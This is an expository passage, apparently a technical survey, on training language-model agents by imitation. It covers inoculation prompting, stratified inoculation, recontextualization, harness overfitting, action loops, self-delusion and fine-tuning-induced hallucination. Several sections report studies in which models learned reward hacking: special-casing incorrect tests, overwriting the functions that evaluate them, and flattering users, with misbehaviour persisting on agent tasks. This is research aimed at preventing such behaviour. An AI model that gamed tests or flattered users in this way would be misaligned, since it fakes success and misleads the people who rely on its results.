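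In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict the triggers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The smaller models gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. For many other prompts, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it began its reply and compared them with the average activations on the training examples.

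This similarity predicted how strongly a prompt revived the harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. The correlations for similarity between the prompts' texts were lower, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, where the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, similarity between activations gave correlations of about 0.9, while text similarity was slightly misleading. The results are correlational and cover one family of models, but they suggest that a developer with access to the model's activations and the training data could rank prompts for testing with little compute.

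A prompt that resembles nothing a user would write might avoid accidental triggers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave where this token appears. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. In a 120-billion-parameter model, this lowered the rate of risky advice when the token was absent from 49% to 21%. However, ordinary inoculation prompting lowered it further, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to the training prompt also still raised misbehaviour when the token was absent.

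One of two changes to the data that reduced leakage in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments was to have the model write its own training answers. GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. Restoring that prompt after training led to harmful replies on other subjects 21.6% of the time when another model had written the answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the latter case, similar or opposite prompts had no effect. The change made little difference for Qwen3-32B, and it is of limited use in cloning, where the demonstrations normally come from someone else.

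The other change was to include reasoning in the training data. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave harmful replies 3.1% of the time after training on another model's full reasoning and answers, and 6.3% after training on the same answers alone. In its reasoning, the other model typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which may work like a longer inoculation prompt.

### Keeping the behaviour you do want

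Inoculating every example also weakens behaviour that the developer wants to keep. In the calculation above, a wanted trait that the prompt doesn't mention corresponds to the middle row, so training under the prompt leaves it at 50% in ordinary use, compared with 99% after training without a prompt. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-4.1, where inoculating against Spanish also made the model use capitals less.

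*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) tested a remedy called stratified inoculation. Most replies in the training data combined wanted and unwanted traits, such as correct technical vocabulary in harmful financial advice. Only 5% of the examples were clean, showing the wanted trait alone. Stratified inoculation trains on these clean examples under varied prompts, including neutral prompts, irrelevant prompts and prompts that forbid the unwanted trait. It repeats the clean examples until they make up 25% of the training, and keeps the inoculation prompt on all the others.

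Across six combinations of model and trait, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than it did after ordinary inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average, nearly as much as models trained entirely on clean examples. Repetition explains part of the improvement. But when Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean examples just as often under the inoculation prompt, the results were worse, so the varied prompts mattered too.

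The method depends on finding examples that are clean. Mistaking a tainted example for a clean one greatly increased the unwanted trait, while inoculating a clean example did little harm, so when sorting trajectories it is safer to treat doubtful ones as tainted. Users can still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it. Replacing some of the tainted replies under the inoculation prompt with clean ones didn't stop such requests from working, but it made them less effective, roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

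### Honest solutions written under a dishonest prompt

Inoculation adds a bad instruction during training. The converse is to have the model write answers under a bad instruction, then train it on those answers with the instruction removed, which is context distillation of undesirable behaviour. Tan and colleagues mention a case study in which removing such context increased reward hacking, which is satisfying a test or score without doing the actual task.

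In that experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to simple programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of them wrong, so a solution could pass them all only by treating particular inputs as special cases. The system prompt encouraged this, and 28% of the solutions did so. The experimenters sampled up to ten solutions per problem, discarded every one that gamed the tests, and checked the rest by hand. They then fine-tuned the same model on 146 honest solutions and the reasoning before them, but left out the system prompt that had encouraged gaming.

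The trained model gamed the tests significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest solutions with the prompt left in place made it game them less often. The experimenters also reported that removing the prompt from honest solutions produced nearly as much gaming as ordinary training on dishonest ones. One critic pointed out that this comparison overstates the effect, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for gaming, which in effect inoculated the model against learning to game.

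Another critic doubted that the result was surprising, since the sample reasoning shown was openly about passing the tests. The experimenters replied that most of the reasoning was less suspicious. Of ten randomly chosen examples, two were as bad as those shown, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. In their fuller count, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

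These figures partly support the critic. A filter on the final code does not check the reasoning, and because the reasoning has a loss mask of 1, the learner is trained to think about the tests without being told to. The effect also appeared when other OpenAI models were trained on the same data. GPT-4o gamed the tests more often after training. GPT-4.1, which already gamed them often, did so less than before, but more than when it was trained with the prompt kept. A bias specific to GPT-4o-mini's outputs would probably not transfer to other models in this way. Training on the code alone would show how much the reasoning contributed, but the experimenters had not run that test.

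*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (ICML 2026) describes a method that reduces gaming by generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training on them as if they had answered a prompt that permits it. Models trained this way did not learn to write special-case code to pass incorrect tests, overwrite the functions that evaluated them, flatter users, or raise their scores at the expense of quality, even though the training signal rewarded these behaviours.

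Using different prompts to write the answers and to train on them seems to be essential. In the experiments on chasing a scoring rule, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request and was fine-tuned on the one that scored best on an easily gamed measure. Using the same prompt for writing and training increased gaming, even when that prompt discouraged it. Gaming fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the writing prompt. The model then followed instructions slightly less well in some tests, which is understandable because it had been trained to behave well when told that it need not. A developer could change the prompt in the same way when training on an expert's trajectories, although these experiments used the model's own answers.

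### From single replies to agents

Almost all of the supervised evidence on inoculation comes from single replies to single requests. This is true of the experiments by Tan, Dubiński, Kwon, O'Brien, Dymkiewicz and their colleagues, and of the study with honest solutions. For an agent, tens of thousands of tokens of history may follow the prompt, and any of that text could weaken the prompt's influence or itself act as a trigger.

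The closest evidence on agents comes from work at Anthropic in 2025, which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. Models learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning with reasoning, and Anthropic then tested them in conversation and on agent tasks. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. Later safety training on conversations removed the misbehaviour from conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks.

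Anthropic also ran a test much closer to cloning, in which it rewrote the prompts of recorded episodes to permit hacking and fine-tuned a model on the edited episodes. The model still misbehaved, especially on agent tasks. Inoculation therefore looks promising when an agent generates its own training data, but this test, the most relevant one, gives little reason to expect that adding a prompt to an expert's recorded trajectories will be enough to prevent misbehaviour.

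### Learning one harness

The evidence on tool definitions comes from agents. SWE-agent-LM models are clones trained on software repairs in the SWE-agent harness. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports how well these models and their base models could write a missing method in Django, a large web framework. In the harness, each model had ten steps and had to open the file itself. Without the harness, it only had to write the method. The table gives each model's score.

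| Model | In the harness | Without the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.6 | 64.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.6 | 66.6 |

The smaller clone learned to use the harness but lost most of its ability to write the same code outside it. The larger one improved in the harness without losing any of that ability. Perhaps a larger network can more easily keep the two kinds of response separate, but the evidence comes from only two models and one kind of task.

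Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared clones across four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, OpenHands spreads planning through the attempt, and mini-swe-agent is about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a shell. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved, with each untrained model listed above the clones made from it.

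| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

SWE-Lego and Nebius trained on trajectories from OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues report that the gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses is 14 to 21 points for the untrained models and 28 to 44 for the clones. They conclude that fine-tuning causes the wider gap.

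The table supports a milder conclusion. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the clone did better than the untrained model in the same harness, so most of what it learned carried over to some degree. Clones can also lose more points because they start from higher scores. Untrained Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, a larger share than any of its three clones lost. The clones' developers reported the clones' OpenHands scores, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other harnesses, so differences in set-up may account for some of the drop.

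Only SWE-Lego in OpenCode scored below the untrained model. It wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't parse, so most of its attempts contained no valid action. A translation layer in the harness might recover much of the loss. Thangarajah and colleagues propose that the other drops occur because clones absorb the planning habits of their training harness. But asking two of the clones to write a plan first raised their scores in Claude Code and OpenCode by only about 2 points, although one of them had scored 24 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands. Differences in prompts, tools and the handling of long outputs could matter just as much.

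Training on varied formats helps an agent perform well in some harnesses but not all. Nex-N1 was trained on trajectories in many formats and did equally well in OpenHands and Claude Code, but its score was half as high in OpenCode and lower still in mini-swe-agent. Much larger training programmes may do better. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) tests one finished model in eight configurations of six families of harness, on the same tasks with the same sampling settings. Its developers conclude that the model's abilities transfer well and don't depend on the conventions of any one harness.

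### Writing the same decision in several formats

Recording new trajectories in every harness is expensive, but a program can rewrite the ones a developer already has. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, separate the expert's decision from the text that expresses it. If u is the decision, such as searching for `parse_date`, and φ is a format, the loss becomes

L = − average over φ of log π(rφ(u) | gφ(c))

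where gφ writes the context in that format and rφ writes the action. In one version the action might be a line of plain text and in another a list in JSON, a standard data format. The program also renames tools, making the same change in their definitions and in the calls. A learner can't do well on all the versions by memorising one string. It has to read the tool definitions to find out how to write the call.

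Chen and Yuille fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on expert trajectories with and without this rewriting. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the rewriting raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 57.1% to 83.4% and the 9-billion-parameter model's from 78.5% to 92.2%. The gains were smaller on other tests. In simulated customer service for a shop, the smaller model's score rose from 18.0% to 22.1% and the larger one's from 21.7% to 23.8%, but these differences were within the variation between training runs.

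Besides adding the new formats, Chen and Yuille inserted mistakes and corrections into some of the histories, so the StableToolBench gain combines the effects of both changes. They separated these effects in a further method, which also trains the learner to prefer the expert's action to a likely mistake of its own. When they left the alternative formats out of that method, the 2-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 90.9% to 88.5% on the usual tasks, but from 85.5% to 75.3% on altered versions of them. The formats therefore seem to help mostly when the context changes.

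It is less certain that this extends to kinds of change the model was not trained on. On seven such kinds, fine-tuning with the rewritten data scored 61.2% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.3%, but the standard deviations across training runs were 21.9 and 15.2 points, respectively.

Rewriting can change how an expert's action is written, but not which action the expert took. An expert with a dedicated editing tool works differently from one with only a shell, so reformatting can't convert one's recordings into the other's, and developers need new ones. *Orchard* (2026), an open project for training agents, collected 107,185 software-repair trajectories, 12,213 of them in OpenHands and the rest in mini-swe-agent. One of its teachers, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, occasionally called tools that OpenHands doesn't define. The developers discarded those trajectories because a learner trained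 on them would have learned to make calls that the harness can't run.

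## Copying past actions and past mistakes

The history in an agent's context shows both what has happened and how the agent has been behaving. If an expert often repeats an action several times in a row, the last action predicts the next one well, and a learner can reach a low loss by copying it while ignoring the new observation. Researchers first studied this problem in driving and simulated control. Language-model agents repeat themselves too, though often for other reasons.

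### A shortcut in the demonstrations

Suppose an expert chooses between two actions and repeats the previous one 95% of the time. A learner that gives each action a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A learner that uses only the previous action, and gives repeating it a probability of 0.95, has an average loss of 0.20. It needs the observation only to predict the other 5% of decisions, which are usually the important ones.

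*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps out. It would then never start to brake on the road. Switching the light on by hand wouldn't change the expert's driving, which would show that the light is an effect of braking and not a cause, but the recordings contain no such intervention. When a clone relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's actions, the failure is called causal confusion.

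To test for it, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the input. The tasks were two simulated control problems, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, where a small symbol on the screen showed the previous action. The networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. Their loss on held-out demonstrations did not reveal the problem. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the other network but scored worse in the game.

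In one driving experiment in a realistic video game, a clone that saw the car's past positions had a lower error on held-out data than one that didn't (0.83 against 0.99). But it drove only 54% as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common form of causal confusion, in which the misleading cue is the expert's last action. Suppose an expert driver waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the expert at every moment except when the car starts moving, yet it would wait at the light forever. They expected this copycat problem when the expert's consecutive actions are alike and the learner can work out the previous action from its observation history.

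One study trained clones on two consecutive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then trained a small separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. If a clone repeats its own past actions, its next action should be easier to predict this way than the expert's, and it was in all six tasks. The squared prediction error was about a third as large for the clone as for the expert in HalfCheetah, a running task, and about a fortieth as large in Humanoid. The clones that were most predictable compared with their experts also tended to earn the least reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

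Predictable actions alone are weaker evidence of harmful copying than they seem, because cloning also makes actions more predictable by averaging out an expert's random variation, as it did for the flight-simulator clones. The robots that fell or never started are better evidence.

### Remedies from control tasks

De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contained a policy for every subset. They then ran policies for different subsets in the environment and used the total reward of each run to estimate which inputs helped. On MountainCar and Hopper, this recovered most of the lost reward within tens of runs and identified the inputs that the expert had used. Asking the expert to label the situations where the policies disagreed most also worked on these two tasks, but not on the Atari games. Hiding inputs at random during training helped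 less on its own.

Wen and colleagues' remedy requires only recorded demonstrations. One part of the network condenses the history into an internal summary, and a second part chooses the action from it. An opposing network is trained to predict the expert's previous action from the summary, while the first part is trained to make that prediction fail. The opposing network also receives the correct current action as input, so the first part is not rewarded for removing information that the previous and current actions share, which the policy may need. They report significant improvements across their tasks.

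Later remedies use other information about which inputs matter, such as recordings of where people look (*GABRIL*, 2025). *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, observes that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, apart from asking an expert during training, which is expensive. It also notes that some researchers blame covariate shift, covered in a later section, rather than causal confusion.

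### What changes with language models

The idea that a learner may copy its past actions came from these experiments, but they provide little evidence of how often this affects a language-model agent. A robot controller chooses an action many times a second, so most of its actions resemble the one before. In the calendar repair, the expert searches, opens, edits, tests and reports, so a learner that copied the previous action would be wrong every time. Scrolling through a page or paging through search results is more repetitive, so the risk probably varies with the task.

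The other condition is easily met, since past commands usually appear word for word in the context. Language models also tend to continue patterns, because pretraining rewards them for predicting text from the text before it. A model may therefore repeat itself even if it has never been trained on expert trajectories.

### Planted errors in a long calculation

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models become less accurate after seeing their own mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts.

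A longer context alone could explain this. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so an old error did not automatically make the new answer wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

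Larger models stayed more accurate over many turns, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, yet their accuracy still fell as errors increased. Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that the models may process each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context.

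Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling them to check their earlier answers helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checking soon filled its context window. Keeping only the most recent turns worked better. This is possible here because the task needs nothing older than the last total, but most agent tasks need older information.

None of this involved fine-tuning, and the task has no error messages or test results that might alert a model to its mistake. Sinha and colleagues also looked for evidence from agents by reading another group's notes on failed attempts at three benchmarks. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But an agent stuck on a hard task also makes one mistake after another, so we can't tell from these notes whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

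### Repeating a wrong answer

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) planted wrong answers in conversations where the user asks the same question again. On geometry problems, wrong answers presented as the model's own earlier replies lowered accuracy by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller models did worse the more often the error appeared.

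Their errors look very much like copying. On a set of difficult four-option science questions, the experimenters planted a randomly chosen wrong option ten times. When the seven smaller models then answered wrongly, they picked the planted option 75% to 99% of the time. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick it a third of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell even though it was allowed to reason before answering, so reasoning doesn't protect every model in every setting. But this experiment differs from the running-total one, where each turn has a new answer. Here the planted answer is a possible reply to the question being asked, and a model may take the earlier replies as evidence that the planted answer is right.

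Training can reduce the effect. Nam and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, both with and without wrong answers planted in the context. On social reasoning tests with three planted mistakes, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model averaged 62.8% after training with planted mistakes and 24.8% after training without them. However, Qwen3-4B gained nothing on logical reasoning, and training with planted mistakes did not reliably help models correct their own errors. Mistakes may also carry over from one task to another. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found that faulty lessons in an agent's stored memory were associated with faulty lessons it later drew from its own attempts.

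### Agents that go in circles

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop in a tool-using agent as a tool call that repeats an earlier one, with the same arguments, and returns the same observation. Running the tests again after an edit is not a loop if the result changes. In one attempt, an agent counting groups of servers on a grid asked three times for the next unvisited server. It got the same answer each time because it had not marked that server as visited.

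Their main test was CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks solved through tool calls. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of attempts with its full history in context. When the harness summarised older turns to keep the context within about 4,000 tokens, the rate rose to 57.3%. Attempts with loops failed 85% of the time, compared with 68% for those without, though difficult tasks may cause both loops and failures.

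They then took 150 points where the agent had begun to loop and rebuilt the context in several ways, without changing the model. The table shows the share of samples in which Qwen3-8B chose the call in question.

| What the context shows | Chose the call (%) |
|---|---|
| The history before the call was first made | 73.7 |
| The same, with a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9 |
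| The history up to just after the first call | 4.9 |
| The full history up to the loop | 16.5 |
| The full history with the first call and its result removed | 53.3 |

The agent was least likely to repeat a call straight after making it, whereas a model that simply copied its last action would be most likely to repeat it then. The agent mostly uses the record of a completed call to see that it need not make the call again, and it loses that information if the record is removed. The record also becomes less effective at preventing repeats as more text follows it. Even with summaries, 25.2% of attempts repeated a call that was still in the context word for word, so missing information can't explain all the loops.

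### Training an agent out of its loops

DeLoop, Chen and colleagues' remedy, takes its training data from the agent's own attempts. For each looping action, it finds the first later action in the same attempt that is different and doesn't loop. In the server example, this is the command that marks the server as visited. Both actions are then paired with the context just before the loop, and the model learns to prefer the later one through direct preference optimisation (DPO). The loss for one pair is

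L = −log σ(β[log(π(A⁺ | c) / π₀(A⁺ | c)) − log(π(A⁻ | c) / π₀(A⁻ | c))])

Here A⁺ is the action that broke the loop, A⁻ is the looping action, π₀ is the model before training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the relative probability of the two actions. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes A⁺ more probable relative to A⁻, so it penalises the looping action directly, whereas the ordinary cloning loss has no term for actions to avoid.

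Chen and colleagues compared this with several kinds of supervised fine-tuning on the same model, all tested with summarised histories.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Attempts with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| SFT on attempts that solved the task | 42.7 | 21.3 |
| SFT on attempts made with the full history | 43.7 | 26.3 |
| SFT on the loop-breaking actions only | 37.7 | 21.3 |
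| DeLoop | 6.1 | 25.9 |

The last two rows use the same 8,000 pairs, so most of DeLoop's advantage over cloning the better actions comes from also training against the worse ones. DeLoop cut the average attempt from 15.0 steps to 4.7, partly because the agent stopped sooner. At points where the untrained agent had looped, the share of samples that ended the task rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. But loops also became rarer at each stage of an attempt, so shorter attempts don't account for the whole drop in looping.

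The 8-billion-parameter model solved hardly any more tasks after training stopped it from looping. Larger models improved more, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rising from 37.7% to 44.8%. The training also made the smaller model less likely to repeat a call when repeating it was reasonable because the result could have changed. It repeated such calls in 36.1% of samples after training, compared with 51.7% before.

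### Past actions usually help

If copying were the main danger, hiding an agent's past actions should improve its performance. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tried this because the models kept repeating the same actions. In the Atari game Phoenix, some models chose one action for almost a whole episode. Holding down the fire button produces only one shot, and no model scored better than random play at the game.

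The test of hidden actions used a different task, moving around a grid to reach a target. Each model received one expert demonstration in its prompt, with no fine-tuning. Ruoss and colleagues hid the model's past actions in the current episode but kept its past observations. This usually made performance worse. With positions given as coordinates, and without a list of legal moves or a request to reason, GPT-4o reached the target in 69% of episodes when the prompt included its past actions and 28% when it didn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with past actions in every setting. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did worse with them when the grid was shown as an image.

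The prompt did not explain the task, so past actions may have helped the models learn what each move does to the coordinates. Copying also does less harm on the grid, since the right move is often the same as the last one. The experiment used models from 2024 and changed only their prompts. The closest evidence from training is vivo AI Lab's phone agent, which did better with full reasoning and past actions in its history, the reverse of what happened in the control tasks.

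### Three causes of the same behaviour

An agent that runs the same search four times may be doing so for one of three reasons. Fine-tuning may have taught it that the last action predicts the next. It may be continuing a pattern in its context, as pretraining taught it to. Or the context may not tell it that the search is finished, or what the search found. The causes call for different remedies, and they predict different results:

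| Test | Shortcut from fine-tuning | Imitation from pretraining | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model before cloning | Little repetition | Repetition already present | Repetition when the record is missing |
| Clone it with past actions in the context | Repetition increases | Not the source of the repetition | Not the source of the repetition |
| Plant repeated actions but keep all the relevant facts | Affects mainly the clone | Affects both models | Little effect |
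| Restore the missing record | Little effect | Little effect | Repetition falls sharply |

A full comparison would start with a pretrained model with no agent training and make two clones of it from the same expert trajectories. One clone would see past actions during training. The other would see only past observations, with short notes of any facts that only the actions had revealed. Experimenters would then give the original model and both clones the same histories, with the past actions shown, hidden or replaced by repeated ones. They would score steps where the expert changed course separately from steps where the expert rightly repeated an action. If the first clone repeated the previous action more often than the other two models on steps where the expert changed course, that would be good evidence that it had learned a shortcut in fine-tuning.

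None of the experiments described here makes this full comparison, though DeLoop comes closest. Its deletion test shows that missing information causes many loops, and Qwen3-8B looped before Chen and colleagues trained it. Their supervised fine-tuning reduced repetition, as did Pan and colleagues' fine-tuning on software repairs. This suggests that a shortcut learned in cloning is not the usual cause of loops in these agents. But Chen and colleagues took their demonstrations from the model's own attempts and did not train a matching copy without past actions.

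However, when they fine-tuned the DeLoop model on successful attempts, its loop rate in a smaller test rose from 6.5% to 29.7%. The new training may have taught it to repeat actions, or may only have undone part of DeLoop's effect. The evidence that the imitation comes from pretraining is also incomplete, because developers had already fine-tuned the models in the planted-error experiments, possibly on agent trajectories.

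## Experts who know more than the model can see

An expert often acts on information that is missing from the learner's context. For example, a support engineer may remember last week's outage, a teacher model may have the correct answer in its prompt, or a developer may remove an instruction from the examples before training. The recorded actions may all be correct, but nothing in the learner's context explains them.

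The best possible clone reproduces the expert's behaviour averaged over the hidden information, however many recordings it learns from. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that the smallest possible average divergence between expert and learner is the conditional mutual information I(A; z | c), where A is the action, z the hidden information and c the context. This measures how much z would help someone who already has c to predict the action, and it is zero only when z wouldn't help at all. Researchers call this remaining error the imitation gap.

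### A guess that becomes evidence

Suppose a support desk receives tickets for two types of fault, A and B, equally often. The ticket text is the same for both, but the expert learns the type from an unrecorded phone call. The expert always runs the matching repair tool, which returns only "Request received", and then tells the customer which fault it was.

At the first turn, the ideal clone runs each tool half the time. At the second turn, the clone sees this choice in its context. In every recording where the expert ran tool A, the ticket was type A and the expert said so. A clone that has just run tool A therefore tells the customer, with probability 1, that the fault was type A. The true probability is still one half, because the clone chose at random and the reply gave no information about the fault. Although the clone's loss on the recordings at this turn is zero, half the customers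 get the wrong repair and a confident false explanation.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-delusion in which a model takes its own action as evidence about the world. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one, so a model of the expert's behaviour predicts a prize with certainty after opening either box.

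The mistake is to treat an action the agent chose as if the expert had chosen it. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the reply. If the expert acted, Bayes' rule says to condition on the action (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

If the agent acted without knowing θ, its action is an intervention, written do(a), and the middle factor drops out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

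The reply still counts as evidence about θ, but the choice of action doesn't. A confounder is a hidden fact, like θ, that influences both the expert's action and what follows it.

The extra factor can outweigh real evidence. Suppose the expert runs the matching tool on 90% of tickets, and the reply now names the correct type 80% of the time. The clone then runs tool A, and the reply names type B. If the clone's choice is treated as an intervention, the chance that the ticket is type A is 20%. Conditioning on the choice raises it to 69%, so the clone will usually tell the customer that the fault was type A.

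Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar case with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which arm was best and pulled it 60% of the time. An imitator that conditioned on its own past choices settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs, while one that treated them as interventions found the best arm in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the same pattern follows from the formulas. An agent that conditions on its own choices can therefore keep repeating a bad one, even if it hasn't learned copying as a shortcut, because it treats each repetition as further evidence that the choice was right.

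### Correcting the delusion, and what it takes

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The learner acts, and the expert then reveals what it would have done at that point. The loss applies to the expert's action, while the learner's own action goes into the history. In the ticket example, half of the learner's uses of tool A now fall on type B tickets, where the expert would name type B, so the learner learns to name each type with probability 0.5. It still can't identify the ticket's type, but it no longer treats its own choice of tool as evidence of it.

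This requires an expert who is available during training, knows the hidden fact for each task and can respond to situations the learner created. Recordings can't replace such an expert. If the learner runs tool B where the recorded expert ran tool A, the rest of that recording no longer applies. A recording that begins with tool B can't be substituted, because it comes from a type B ticket. A bigger dataset or a better model doesn't remove the bias. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem that would require assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

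Delusions matter less when the environment soon reveals the hidden fact. In the calendar repair, a wrong guess about the faulty file leads to a failing test, and a few such results outweigh what the model inferred from its own first guess. The risk is greatest when tool replies contain little information, as in the ticket example.

### Stating facts the learner cannot know

Averaging affects only the parts of the expert's behaviour that depend on the hidden information. The support expert always names a type and never writes "I can't tell which", so the clone learns to name a type every time, even though it is guessing which one. For the same reason, demonstrations that state facts the learner doesn't know teach it to state such facts whether or not it knows them. Here the hidden information may be something the expert remembers but the learner never learned in pretraining.

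The most direct tests of this argument use question answering rather than agent tasks. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a set of human-written conversations into separate claims and checked which ones a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model already knew. For each claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer that supported it and at most two produced an answer that contradicted it.

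They then trained the model on three versions of the data. Each version had the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the share of factual claims known to the model differed. The table shows how the trained models did when asked for biographies of 500 people.

| Training claims the model knew (%) | Refusals | Claims supported by evidence (%) | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
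| 100 | 214 | 51.8 | 2,679 |
| 50 | 13 | 39.5 | 4,268 |
| 0 | 4 | 39.1 | 3,680 |

The refusals are the strongest evidence for the argument, because all three versions contained the same number of them. When the answers contained only known claims, the examples fitted a simple rule: answer if you know, and refuse if you don't. The unknown claims in the other versions probably obscured that rule. The higher accuracy comes partly from the refusals, since the model skipped many people it would have got wrong. It also gave fewer correct facts overall. The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the answers with no known claims were shorter.

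Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, present evidence for a different explanation. They trained models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, then tested the models on other facts they had known before training. Accuracy on those facts fell about 15 points from its peak, but it stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

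To find out why learning new facts can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. At a smaller scale, partly random names had intermediate effects. Kaplan and colleagues argue that if the model were learning to answer regardless of what it knows, both kinds of name should lower accuracy by similar amounts. They conclude that new facts interfere with the stored facts they resemble.

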